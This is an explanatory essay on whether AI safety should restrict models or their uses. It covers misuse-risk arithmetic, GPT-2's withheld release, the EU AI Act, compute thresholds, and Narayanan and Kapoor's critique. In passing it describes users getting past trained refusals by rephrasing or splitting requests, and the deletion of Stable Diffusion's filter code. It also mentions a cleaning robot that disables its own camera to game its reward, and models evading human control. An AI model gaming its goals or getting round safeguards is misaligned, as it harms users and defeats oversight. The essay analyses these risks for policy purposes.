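# Does AI safety mean preventing dangerous models or preventing harmful uses?

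## Model, user and harm: what the question asks

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. It includes very different kinds of work. Some people test whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon. Others check who the chatbot's customers are, prosecute people who use it for fraud, or fix software that an attacker would break into. Any of these might prevent the same injury. Even people who agree that AI should be safe disagree about which of these counts as "AI safety", who should do the work, and what the law should require.

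### Models, products and safeguards

A *model* is the set of numbers that a trained AI system has learned, together with what those numbers can compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a modern model as a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. The learned numbers are the strengths of the connections between units, which engineers call *weights*. During training, an algorithm processes a very large quantity of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The finished weights are stored in a large file. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while copying the file costs almost nothing, and a good part of the dispute follows from that difference in cost.

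*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with contributors from 13 countries, defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. The same model can power a homework helper, a bank's customer service and a programming tool. Each of those products can have accounts, logs and terms of service, which the model's weights don't have on their own.

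A *capability* is what a model can do when someone tries to get it to, whether or not it normally would. A *safeguard* is a measure that stops a capability from being used. From the outside, it can be hard to tell a missing capability from a safeguard. If a chatbot declines to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but have been trained to refuse. In the second case, a determined user may still get the information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Most capabilities have both good and bad uses (a model that writes working software can also write malware), so removing one altogether usually means losing its good uses too.

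Some safeguards are in the model's weights (trained refusal) and others are in the product around them (filters, account monitoring). This distinction matters most for an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's permission. Users can run the model without the product's safeguards and can often remove the trained ones too, and the developer cannot recall the weights after release. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes an early case in which users of the first versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

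### From capability to harm

An AI capability does not cause harm by itself. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its example is spear phishing, which is sending a deceptive message written for a particular victim.

Suppose a company trains a model that writes fluent, persuasive email (development) and puts it on sale (diffusion). A criminal uses it to write messages to employees of an arms manufacturer (use). One employee falls for the message, and the criminal gets into confidential files (initial harm). The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result (impact).

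Somebody could step in before each of these. The developer could train the model to refuse such requests, or sell access only through an API, which lets customers send requests to the model while the weights stay on the developer's own computers. The manufacturer could keep its staff's names and addresses off the internet, and the state could deter the criminal with a credible threat of prison. Staff training and warning tools make the message less likely to work. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the company could also plant false documents on its servers in advance, so that a thief who breaks in cannot tell which designs are real. They call measures applied to the model and its release "capability-modifying", and all later measures "adaptation".

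Someone who acts later knows more about how a model is being used. A question about the best ways to break into a network may come from a thief or from the network's security staff, and the developer of a chatbot usually cannot tell which, but the network's owner can. Anderljung and Hazell conclude that restrictions on capabilities tend to be blunt, and that measures nearer the harm will more often affect only the harmful cases. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) agree, but add that somebody then has to monitor individual uses, at a scale that may be impractical, and that the job can fall to people with neither the money nor the incentive to do it. Waiting also fails when the harm is fast or irreversible.

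### The chain as a product

One line of arithmetic holds most of this chain:

*expected harm = number of users × share who intend harm × added chance of success due to the model × share that gets past downstream defences × loss*

"Expected" means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. *Downstream defences* are protections at the place where harm would occur, such as email filtering or software patching.

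All the numbers in this example are invented. A model has 1,000,000 users. One in 100,000 is malicious, which makes ten people, and each attempts one attack. The model raises each person's chance of mounting a working attack by one percentage point, so it adds 0.1 working attacks on average. Defences stop half of those, leaving 0.05. Each attack that gets through causes $1 billion in damage, so the expected harm is 0.05 × $1 billion, or $50 million.

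The $50 million is an average over about nineteen cases in twenty where the model adds no successful attack and one where it adds a billion-dollar loss. A year with no added attack would therefore be very little evidence that the figure was right or wrong.

Halving any one factor halves the result, to $25 million, but the people who pay care which factor is halved.

| Factor | Halved from and to | One way to do it | Who bears most of the cost |
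|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 1,000,000 to 500,000 | A narrower release | The developer, and the people who lose access |
| Share who intend harm | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000 | Identity checks; prosecution | Honest users who must prove who they are; police and courts |
| Added chance of success | 1% to 0.5% | Trained refusal, filters | The developer, and legitimate researchers whose requests it blocks |
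| Share that gets past defences | 50% to 25% | Email filtering, faster patching | Defenders: the companies, hospitals and agencies under attack |
| Loss | $1 billion to $500 million | Backups, recovery plans | Possible victims, insurers, taxpayers |

The narrower release takes the model away from 500,000 people, of whom about five meant any harm. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose judging a measure by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is how much the measure reduces misuse divided by how much it reduces legitimate use. A higher product makes a stronger case for the measure.

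In the invented example, $50 million of harm spread over a million users is $50 each, so if the average honest user gets $50 of benefit from the model, the value ratio is 1. Now add a filter that blocks nine of the ten malicious users and, by mistake, 1% of everyone else. The targetedness ratio is 90 to 1, and multiplying it by the value ratio gives 90. The filter prevents $45 million of harm and destroys $500,000 of benefit, but it turns away roughly 10,000 honest users to stop nine malicious ones. If half of the blocked malicious users get the same help from a rival's model, the product falls to 45.

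### Where the numbers come from

Criminals sent phishing emails before there were chatbots, so only the risk a model adds should count against it. People in the field call this its *marginal risk*. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate it. Analysts first put numbers on what attackers achieve with little or no AI. Experts then judge how much each number would change, given a model's scores on certain tests, and a computer simulation combines their answers.

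*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sum to compare the danger limits that AI companies set for themselves. For each type of attack, it multiplies the yearly number of attempts, the chance of success and the loss per success, once with AI and once without, and takes the difference. In this version the model can raise any of the three. Suppose the ten malicious users in the earlier example each have a 2% chance of success without the model and a 3% chance with it. If the model also makes attacks so easy that twenty people try instead of ten, the expected number of working attacks rises from 0.2 to 0.6. That increase of 0.4 is four times the earlier figure and amounts to $200 million in expected harm.

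The chance of success also depends on a chain of steps. An attacker has to get through every phase of an intrusion, so Anterola and colleagues multiply the phases' probabilities together. If there are five phases, each with a 40% chance (again, an invented figure), the attacker succeeds about 1% of the time. If each chance rises to 50%, the attacker succeeds about 3% of the time. Modest help at every phase therefore triples the chance of success in this example, whereas a model that helps a lot with one phase but not with the others may add little. Where the attacker has a choice of routes, only one has to work, so closing one leaves the rest open.

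Estimates of these factors are still uncertain. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack and finds that AI raised the estimated risk in seven. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed, and none dominated. These results are tentative model outputs rather than counts of attacks, and the model's developers published them partly to invite criticism.

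Anterola and colleagues also add a multiplier for how a developer releases a model. Public access through an API counts as 1, restricted access as less than 1, and open weights can count as more than 1, because anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. For a model about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected users in April 2026, they calculate that keeping added harm below $1 billion a year would require limiting exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. They chose many of the inputs themselves and call the results illustrative. The calculation is useful mainly for its structure, in which the same weights can be tolerable under one form of release and intolerable under another.

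### Harm that no user intended

Everything so far concerns *misuse*, harm that a person brings about on purpose with an AI system. Set the share of malicious users to zero and the whole product is zero, however powerful the model. That cannot be the full account, because AI systems also cause *accidents*, harm from their behaviour that nobody intended. (Researchers were sorting AI risks under these two headings well before chatbots were in wide use.) The total needs a second term:

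*expected harm = misuse, as above + accidents*

The accident term has different factors and can be written as the number of tasks people give the system × the chance that a task goes badly wrong × the share of failures nobody catches × the loss. In another invented example, a million honest users each set 100 tasks a year, one task in ten million goes badly wrong, people catch half of those failures in time, and each of the others costs $10 million. The expected harm is again $50 million, and identity checks would not reduce it because the users are honest.

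Some accidents can happen without a customer using the system. A developer can run a model inside the company before any release (*internal deployment*), and Bernardi and colleagues point out that people can, in some cases, lose control of an AI system that has no "user". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts such loss of control under "malfunctions", together with everyday failures such as invented facts and faulty code. It has a further category, systemic risks, for effects of wide adoption such as lost jobs or weakened critical thinking. These effects don't fit well under either "dangerous models" or "harmful uses", since there is often no single harmful event.

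### Four answers

There are four basic positions in the dispute over where to act. Most people in the field would accept some of each, but they disagree about which to rely on most.

One view is that AI safety means restricting the model before a dangerous capability reaches anyone, because one developer's decision then covers every later user. A policy based on this view would require developers to test their most capable models before release and hold back any that cross a set danger limit. Anderljung and Hazell think restricting capabilities is justified when later measures are too weak, the possible harm is large, and the restriction can leave most legitimate use unaffected. Restricting the model may also help prevent accidents, if it changes how the model behaves or keeps it out of use.

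Others would screen the user. A capability that is dangerous in a stranger's hands may be valuable to a hospital or a security team, so the developer should keep it and choose who gets it. Under this policy, called *trusted access*, the developer gives stronger or less restricted capabilities only to people and organisations it has vetted. The policy depends on the developer keeping control of the weights and on the vetting being hard to fool.

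A third camp would punish or regulate the use. The same image generator makes art and sexual images of real people without their consent, and only the second is wrong, so the law should name the second. Curl and Rozenshtein report that nearly all American states now have laws against such images. Rules for businesses that use AI in hiring or lending follow the same reasoning, and they can cover mistakes as well as malice. Penalties need a defendant within reach, though, and an anonymous criminal abroad may not be. (Whether a statute should apply to a model, a use or a company is a further legal question.)

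The remaining answer is to reduce the harm, assuming that some attackers will get capable models whatever anyone does. A government that takes this view might pay for faster repair of software flaws in hospitals and power grids. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* moved partly in this direction by making "societal resilience" a fourth branch of safety research, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Curl and Rozenshtein also advise lawmakers to strengthen defences where they can, but make an exception for harms that have no workable defence, such as nuclear weapons.

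## 2016 to 2023: how the model became a target of safety rules

In 2016, AI safety had little to do with people who meant harm. That year, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an agenda for research on accidents. They noted that public discussions often called this work "AI safety". They wrote that they also strongly supported research on privacy, security and fairness, but left it out of their agenda.

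### Accidents, hostile users and structures

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. Its designers might reward it for moving a box across the room, and it knocks over a vase on the way because nobody gave it a reason to avoid vases. Or they might reward it for seeing no mess, and it switches off its own camera. In both cases the designers specified the wrong goal. They might also have the right goal but be unable to check it often enough. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object. Or it may learn by experiment and put a wet mop into an electrical socket. All of these are problems for whoever designs and trains the system, and they can occur without anyone misusing it.

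A workshop in Oxford in February 2017 started a different line of work. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, asked what happens when the system does exactly what its user wants and the user is a criminal, a terrorist or a repressive government. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, so that more people could mount them against more targets, and to make some new attacks possible, such as imitating a person's voice or steering thousands of small drones at once. They did not call this AI safety. In their description, safety researchers worked on unintended harm, and malicious use was a neighbouring subject. (Dario Amodei, who later became head of the AI company Anthropic, was an author of both papers, so the boundary did not separate two groups of people.)

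Brundage and colleagues also deliberately excluded indirect effects such as mass unemployment, and dangers from competition among people who mean no harm, such as developers who neglect safety to get ahead of each other.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe called much of that remainder *structural* risk. Their example was the railways of 1914. On one disputed account of the First World War's origins, interlocking train timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped widen the war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. An AI equivalent would be data analysis good enough to find another country's hidden missile submarines. A government that fears losing its ability to retaliate has a reason to strike first, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting.

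Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish misuse, accidents and structural risks by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. A misuse would not have happened if the criminal had behaved better, nor an accident if the engineer had been more careful. When the risk is structural, someone else would have faced the same pressure and probably done the same thing.

| Category | What it counts | What it leaves out |
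|---|---|---|
| Accident | Harm from a system that behaves in ways its designers did not intend | A system that works perfectly for a criminal |
| Misuse | Harm that somebody brings about on purpose | Honest mistakes, careless use, the side effects of wide adoption |
| Structural risk | Harm from incentives and competition, whether AI changes them or they change how people build AI | Often, anyone whom a court could hold responsible |

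Some real cases fit more than one category. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision software. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The accident had a structural cause, and better vision software would not have prevented it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) likewise matches three of the 2016 problems with real cases and looks for difficulties that a technical diagnosis misses.

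The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The last category only partly matches Zwetsloot and Dafoe's, which covered causes, such as a race between rivals, whereas the report's covers effects, such as lost jobs. The 2025 edition listed different systemic risks, including market concentration, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, according to a critique of that edition, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). The critique also objects to treating reliability as safety. A model can be reliable and still unsafe, for example if it gives a poisoner correct instructions every time.

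These categories lead to different policies. If safety means preventing accidents, the work naturally focuses on the model and its training process. If safety also covers deliberate misuse, someone has to decide whether to withhold the model from hostile users or catch them later. A developer had to make that decision publicly in 2019.

### Withholding GPT-2

Three days after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article appeared, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening sentence for several paragraphs and mostly make sense, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish a much smaller version and withhold the full model,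 the training data and the training code. This was the first prominent case of a developer withholding a model for fear of misuse.

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abuse and automate spam and phishing. The company knew that other researchers could build a similar model, but it hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right.

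Critics responded within days. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the fast.ai website, set out a case for release, a side of the question which it said had received little careful thought. The digital-rights group EFF objected to how OpenAI had withheld the model and warned of the risks of hinting at dangers without backing up the claim, but took no position on whether withholding it was correct.

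In May OpenAI turned the refusal into a *staged release*, publishing larger and larger versions with time in between to see what happened. The versions had 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and finally the full 1.5 billion (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Synced (2019), a technology news site, dates the full release to 5 November. Meanwhile, four outside institutions studied the model under agreement.

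Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found news stories written by GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small gain between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. This was an early example of reasoning from marginal risk, but the baseline was a model that OpenAI had itself released in August. Compared with the version released in May, the full model gained 0.84 points, more than four times its 0.19-point gain over the August version. If a developer always compares its next release only with its previous one, small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

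The Middlebury Institute of International Studies further trained copies of GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist) and got usable propaganda for each, so the model did have the capability that OpenAI feared. OpenAI built a detector for GPT-2's output that was right about 95% of the time, but judged that this was not good enough to use on its own. For example, if 100 of 10,000 posts on a forum were machine-written and the detector erred 5% of the time on both human and machine text, it would catch 95 of the machine-written posts but also flag 495 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be false positives.

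Solaiman and colleagues watched public forums and found people discussing misuse but nobody carrying it out on any scale. The people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning, and most of the discussion had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues suspected that the press coverage had prompted it. They acknowledged that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminal groups were doing.

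The lack of evidence of misuse could mean that OpenAI overstated the danger, that the delay worked, that GPT-2 was too clumsy to be worth misusing, or that the misuse went unseen. It is clearer that OpenAI had little control over when others would get such a model. Students at Brown University published a similar one before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2, and by November other organisations had released larger ones. Withholding the model delayed access by nine months at most, and only because few people could yet build one.

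The method also works only if nobody leaks the model's weights. In 2022, Stability AI also began by offering access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through its own servers. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

### A European law about purposes

Legislators were working on AI in the same years, but at first they focused on its uses rather than on models. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which sorted AI systems by *intended purpose*, the use a provider states in its instructions and marketing. It would ban a few purposes, such as social scoring by public authorities. A longer list of "high-risk" purposes included hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and policing, and safety parts of products such as medical devices. Anyone selling a system for one of these would have to manage its risks,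 keep records, check its data and provide for human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes would need labels, and most other software would face no new duties.

This rule was based almost entirely on use, which made sense for the software its drafters had in mind. A program that ranks job applicants can ruin someone's prospects in a way that a film recommender using the same statistics can't, so the rule could treat them differently without considering how capable either program was.

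Language models have no purpose of this kind. The same model can write advertisements, fix computer code and rank job applicants. If its developer never intended it for hiring, the high-risk duties fall mainly on the firm that turns it into a hiring tool. That firm may have ten employees and no access to the training data, so it can't do much of the checking that the law asks for. The developer could, but isn't required to. The duties also don't cover a criminal who uses the model to write malware, because he hasn't put a system on the market for a listed purpose. This gap became hard to ignore when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the law was still under negotiation.

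The final Act, in force since August 2024, kept the list of purposes and added duties for providers of "general-purpose" models. Every provider must document its model, give information to the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though open-weight models get some exemptions. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights from theft and test the models, including by attacking them as an adversary would. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but a provider can contest the presumption. The Commission can also add models on other grounds, such as their number of users.

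A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such chips, running without any waste, would need about 12 days. Only organisations with a large data centre, or the money to rent one, are therefore likely to reach the threshold. The threshold does not depend on whether a model is used in hiring, medicine or crime. A paper from the summer of 2023 shows most clearly why lawmakers would want such a trigger.

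### The case for regulating the frontier

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues called for government regulation of the most capable models. The group's 24 members came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They focused on general-purpose models whose capabilities could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. They did not think any model then on the market was this capable, but they thought the next generation might be and that regulators should prepare for it.

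Anderljung and colleagues base their argument on the claim that nobody can list in advance everything a model will be able to do. The stronger evidence for this comes from models already in use. Users found that models solved problems better when told to reason step by step, and a model can gain new abilities after release from further training or from tools such as a search engine. The weaker evidence is that particular abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, have sometimes appeared quite suddenly as developers added computation, even though average error fell smoothly. Sceptics reply that these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and mostly disappear if a nearly right answer gets partial credit. Anderljung and colleagues answer that an all-or-nothing result is often what matters, as with whether a car crashes.

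Even a developer that knows about a dangerous capability may struggle to block it, because users keep finding ways around trained refusals and the developer often can't tell a harmful request from an innocent one.

A capability spreads after a developer first builds it. In 2023, training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars but running it cost very little, so many more people could misuse a model than build one. After Meta shared LLaMA with approved researchers in February 2023, users posted its weights on public websites within a week. Other developers commonly matched a new model within one or two years of its announcement, even without access to its weights. Thieves can also steal a model before its release, when there are no users to regulate.

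For Anderljung and colleagues, this means that rules for identifiable users in sensitive sectors, such as hospitals, will miss some of the worst cases, because terrorists will not obey a regulator. They therefore wanted governments to act at every stage, including during training, and proposed standards for developers, reporting to show regulators what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the rules. The strongest means of enforcement would be to require a licence to release a frontier model, or even to train one. They compared a training licence to the American certificates for testing experimental aircraft and to the registration of laboratories that hold dangerous germs. They also warned that licensing the models of 2023 could be too burdensome, and reserved it for when there was stronger evidence of large-scale danger.

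A finished model's test results would determine what its developer may do with it. A model with no severe risks would need no extra restrictions. If the results were unclear, the developer might keep the weights from risky parties and monitor the model for perhaps a year. A model with both dangerous and safe uses could be released with identity checks and monitoring. If the developer couldn't control the danger, it should not release the model and should consider deleting it.

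Rules for models must specify which models they cover, and regulators would like to know this before training starts, when there is no model to test. Anderljung and colleagues made no firm recommendation, but one option they discussed was to cover any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The number of operations is objective, developers can calculate it in advance, and it correlates roughly with how capable the model will be. At the prices of the time, that much computation cost about $100 million or more, so no university laboratory would exceed the threshold unintentionally.

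On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies training a model above it had to tell the federal government and report their safety test results and how they protected the weights. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, presumably because a small specialised model might be dangerous where a small chatbot would not. The order did not require a licence or forbid any release. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, but California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, and later state laws also used the 10^26 threshold.

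Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their case assumes highly capable models will continue to need large resources. If millions of people could afford to build one, they wrote, governments might do better to regulate uses and protect people against attacks. They also worried that licences could entrench the companies that hold them, and that governments could abuse the power to decide who builds AI.

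Four months earlier, Anderljung and Hazell had asked when restricting a capability is worth the beneficial use it prevents. One of their conditions was that the restriction should reduce misuse much more than ordinary use, and their examples show how important this is. A filter on DALL-E 2, an image generator, blocked a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, without preventing any identifiable harm. Someone who uses AI to design a new poison still has to make it, so controls on the ingredients can stop them without restricting the chemistry software.

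By this standard, a compute threshold looks very bad if it works as a ban, since nearly everyone who uses a very large model uses it for something harmless. If it instead triggers testing and reporting, it places almost no burden on users. Much of the later dispute over thresholds is about whether they would work as bans or as triggers for testing and reporting.

### "Regulate the use"

Anderljung and colleagues thank Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, for his comments on their paper, but he was not persuaded by it. In his essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, published the same month, he argued that licensing and surveillance of AI development would probably fail, and might do great damage if they succeeded.

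Howard argued that a model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen. Its developer can't guarantee that nobody will do harm with it, because users decide what to do with it and anyone who has the weights can retrain it. Developers therefore can't fully comply with a rule that requires models to be safe, and they can come close only by keeping the weights from nearly everyone. That leaves a few companies and governments with full use of a very powerful technology, while the public gets whatever restricted version they choose to offer. Howard thought this concentration of power was itself a safety problem, one that gets worse as AI becomes more powerful. He wanted the law to govern how people use AI, especially in high-risk applications, and to leave development open so that many more people can study the models and build defences.

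His argument uses the other side's most alarming premise against its conclusion. If these models will be so powerful, it matters a great deal who controls them, and licensed companies are not obviously a safe choice. Anderljung and colleagues had listed the same danger among their uncertainties, but they proposed to handle it with competition policy and limits on government power, which is a lot to ask of new institutions.

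Howard's argument is weaker on the cases that had most worried supporters of safety rules for models. The threat of punishment works better against a bank that lends unfairly than against someone who releases a virus and doesn't expect to live. For cases like the virus, Howard has to rely on openness helping defenders more than attackers. That may be true of software, where a defender can use the same model to find and repair the flaw. There is less reason to expect it in biology, because a vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than an infection takes to spread. The disagreement therefore depends largely on two things that neither side could measure in 2023: how likely the irreversible cases are and how badly the holders of concentrated power would behave.

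### What a compute threshold misses

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, was listed as an author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, although the paper notes that being listed does not mean endorsing all of it. A year later, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she criticized compute thresholds, arguing that the link between computation and risk is uncertain and changes fast. She called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

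Fixed computation thresholds become outdated partly because training methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. An ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would then take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, far below the old American threshold, and would fall below the European one in 2027. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this and suggested lowering the threshold by a formula, much as governments adjust sums of money for inflation, but the European and American rules started with fixed numbers.

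*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes other ways a model can become more dangerous with little increase in its training computation. A user can let it reason for longer, or have it try a problem a hundred times and keep the best answer, which uses more computation only after training. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, a method known as *distillation*, and get comparable abilities with much less computation. Further training for a special task usually takes less than 1% of the original computation, so a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations could gain a new specialty and stay below the EU's threshold.

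The threshold also covers too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26, with more added each year than the last. Most of these will be far from the frontier by then. A regulator would be reviewing safety files on models that are no longer a concern, while a better model trained with less compute falls below the threshold. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of files to review, but it would also leave out more of the capable models.

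Defenders of thresholds concede most of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), call them one tool among many and not sufficient alone. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to pick out models for closer scrutiny, such as capability tests and incident monitoring. Heim and Koessler see counting operations and testing capabilities as complementary. They would use the count to choose which models to test, and the test results to decide what happens next.

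That is a good answer for the largest models, because a company that spends heavily on training can afford testing, and somebody should probably examine what it has made. It does less to address the worry about small, efficient models, since any model the filter misses is never tested. Hooker's objection is therefore stronger against a law that uses computation to decide which models are safe than against one that uses it to decide which models to examine first. The EU's law is closer to the second kind, because the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

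### The EU Act in 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, which were central to the 2021 proposal, were due to apply the same day, but lawmakers postponed them. The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

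For now, Europe regulates models more than their uses. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants does not have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements until the end of 2027. The company that makes the model inside that software already has to document it, and if training took more than 10^25 operations, the company also has to test the model for dangers unrelated to hiring.

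## 2024: the argument that safety is not a property of models

In March 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) challenged an assumption behind compute thresholds and much safety testing. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they wrote that almost everyone in the field treated safety as something a model either has or lacks. Companies attacked their own models before release to look for dangerous behaviour, a practice called *red teaming*. Researchers tried to make trained refusals harder to evade. Lawmakers looked for the amount of training computation at which a model becomes risky enough to regulate, and seemed to have settled on 10^26 operations without a very good reason.

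Narayanan and Kapoor thought this work had limits. Whether an output does harm usually depends on how somebody uses it. The model has no access to how its output will be used, because a person who means harm can leave that out of the request. It must therefore treat harmful and harmless requests alike, and will either refuse honest people or help dishonest ones.

### Phishing, biology and disinformation

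A phishing email might tell someone that a project deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment, just as an ordinary office email might. The damage comes from the attachment or the linked web page, which the criminal doesn't need to show the model. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor had found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person from public information. They concluded that a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails.

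Suppose 10,000 people ask a model for a short email about an urgent deadline, and ten of them are criminals whose requests look like everyone else's. If the model refuses half of the requests, it stops five criminals and turns away 4,995 honest users. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, the targetedness ratio is 1, because the refusals reduce misuse and legitimate use by the same share. An email scanner at the receiving end can examine any links in the message. If it catches nine of the ten malicious emails and wrongly blocks one in 1,000 of the others, it stops more criminals than the refusals do and inconveniences only about ten honest people.

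The biology example supports the same conclusion for a different reason. People worried that models would tell terrorists how to create dangerous germs, but Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this information was already on the internet. A terrorist would still have to get the raw materials, grow cells without killing them or catching an infection, and spread the finished weapon. A model could help with some of these steps, as it can with most knowledge work, but most of the terrorist's questions would be about general biology. A model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped a terrorist.

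With disinformation, the harmful part may come after the model has finished. Even if a model refused every request to write something false, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought unlikely, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of real news stories and add a misleading frame later. They cited research which found that true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false material did. They made a similar point about students who cheat, since a model can't tell whether a question is somebody's homework.

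The phishing example supports the conclusion better than the biology example does. A phisher's request can be word for word the same as a marketer's, so improving the model would not help it tell them apart. In biology, harmful and legitimate requests overlap a lot, but not completely. Many people have good reasons to ask how to keep cells alive, and far fewer have good reasons to ask how to make a particular virus spread more easily between people. A model that refused only the second kind of question would still help a terrorist with the rest of the work, but it would hinder honest biologists much less than a model that refused the whole subject.

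The phishing example also depends on the criminal giving the model only a small part of the work. If one model searches the victim's profile, writes the email, builds the attachment and copies the stolen files, it has most of the missing context. The criminal could divide the work between several accounts or models, though that takes more effort.

### The exceptions and a corrected footnote

Narayanan and Kapoor allowed a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. Their other example was copyrighted text that a model has memorised and repeats.

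The first version of the essay also listed sexual images of real people made without their consent as an exception. A reader on Twitter pointed out that these fit the rule, and Narayanan and Kapoor corrected themselves in a footnote. A model can't determine whether the person pictured has consented, so it can avoid making such images only by refusing to make any intimate images. Many developers have their models do this, and Narayanan and Kapoor call it a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

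This correction shows that the model can still be the right place to prevent harm, even when it lacks context. A blanket refusal has a targetedness ratio of 1 for both nude images and emails. It is worthwhile if the blocked requests would do more harm than good in total, which is plausible for nude images but clearly false for emails. The developer can judge this by roughly estimating the total harm and good from a class of requests, without knowing which users are honest.

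The essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor thought their argument also applied, less strongly, to accidents, bias and some other failures, but they did not develop it for those. They accepted that studying the model makes sense where people rely too much on its answers, such as when chatbots give wrong information about an election. They did not discuss models that cause serious damage through their own behaviour when no user intends harm, a situation in which the model's properties matter most directly.

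### What Narayanan and Kapoor wanted instead

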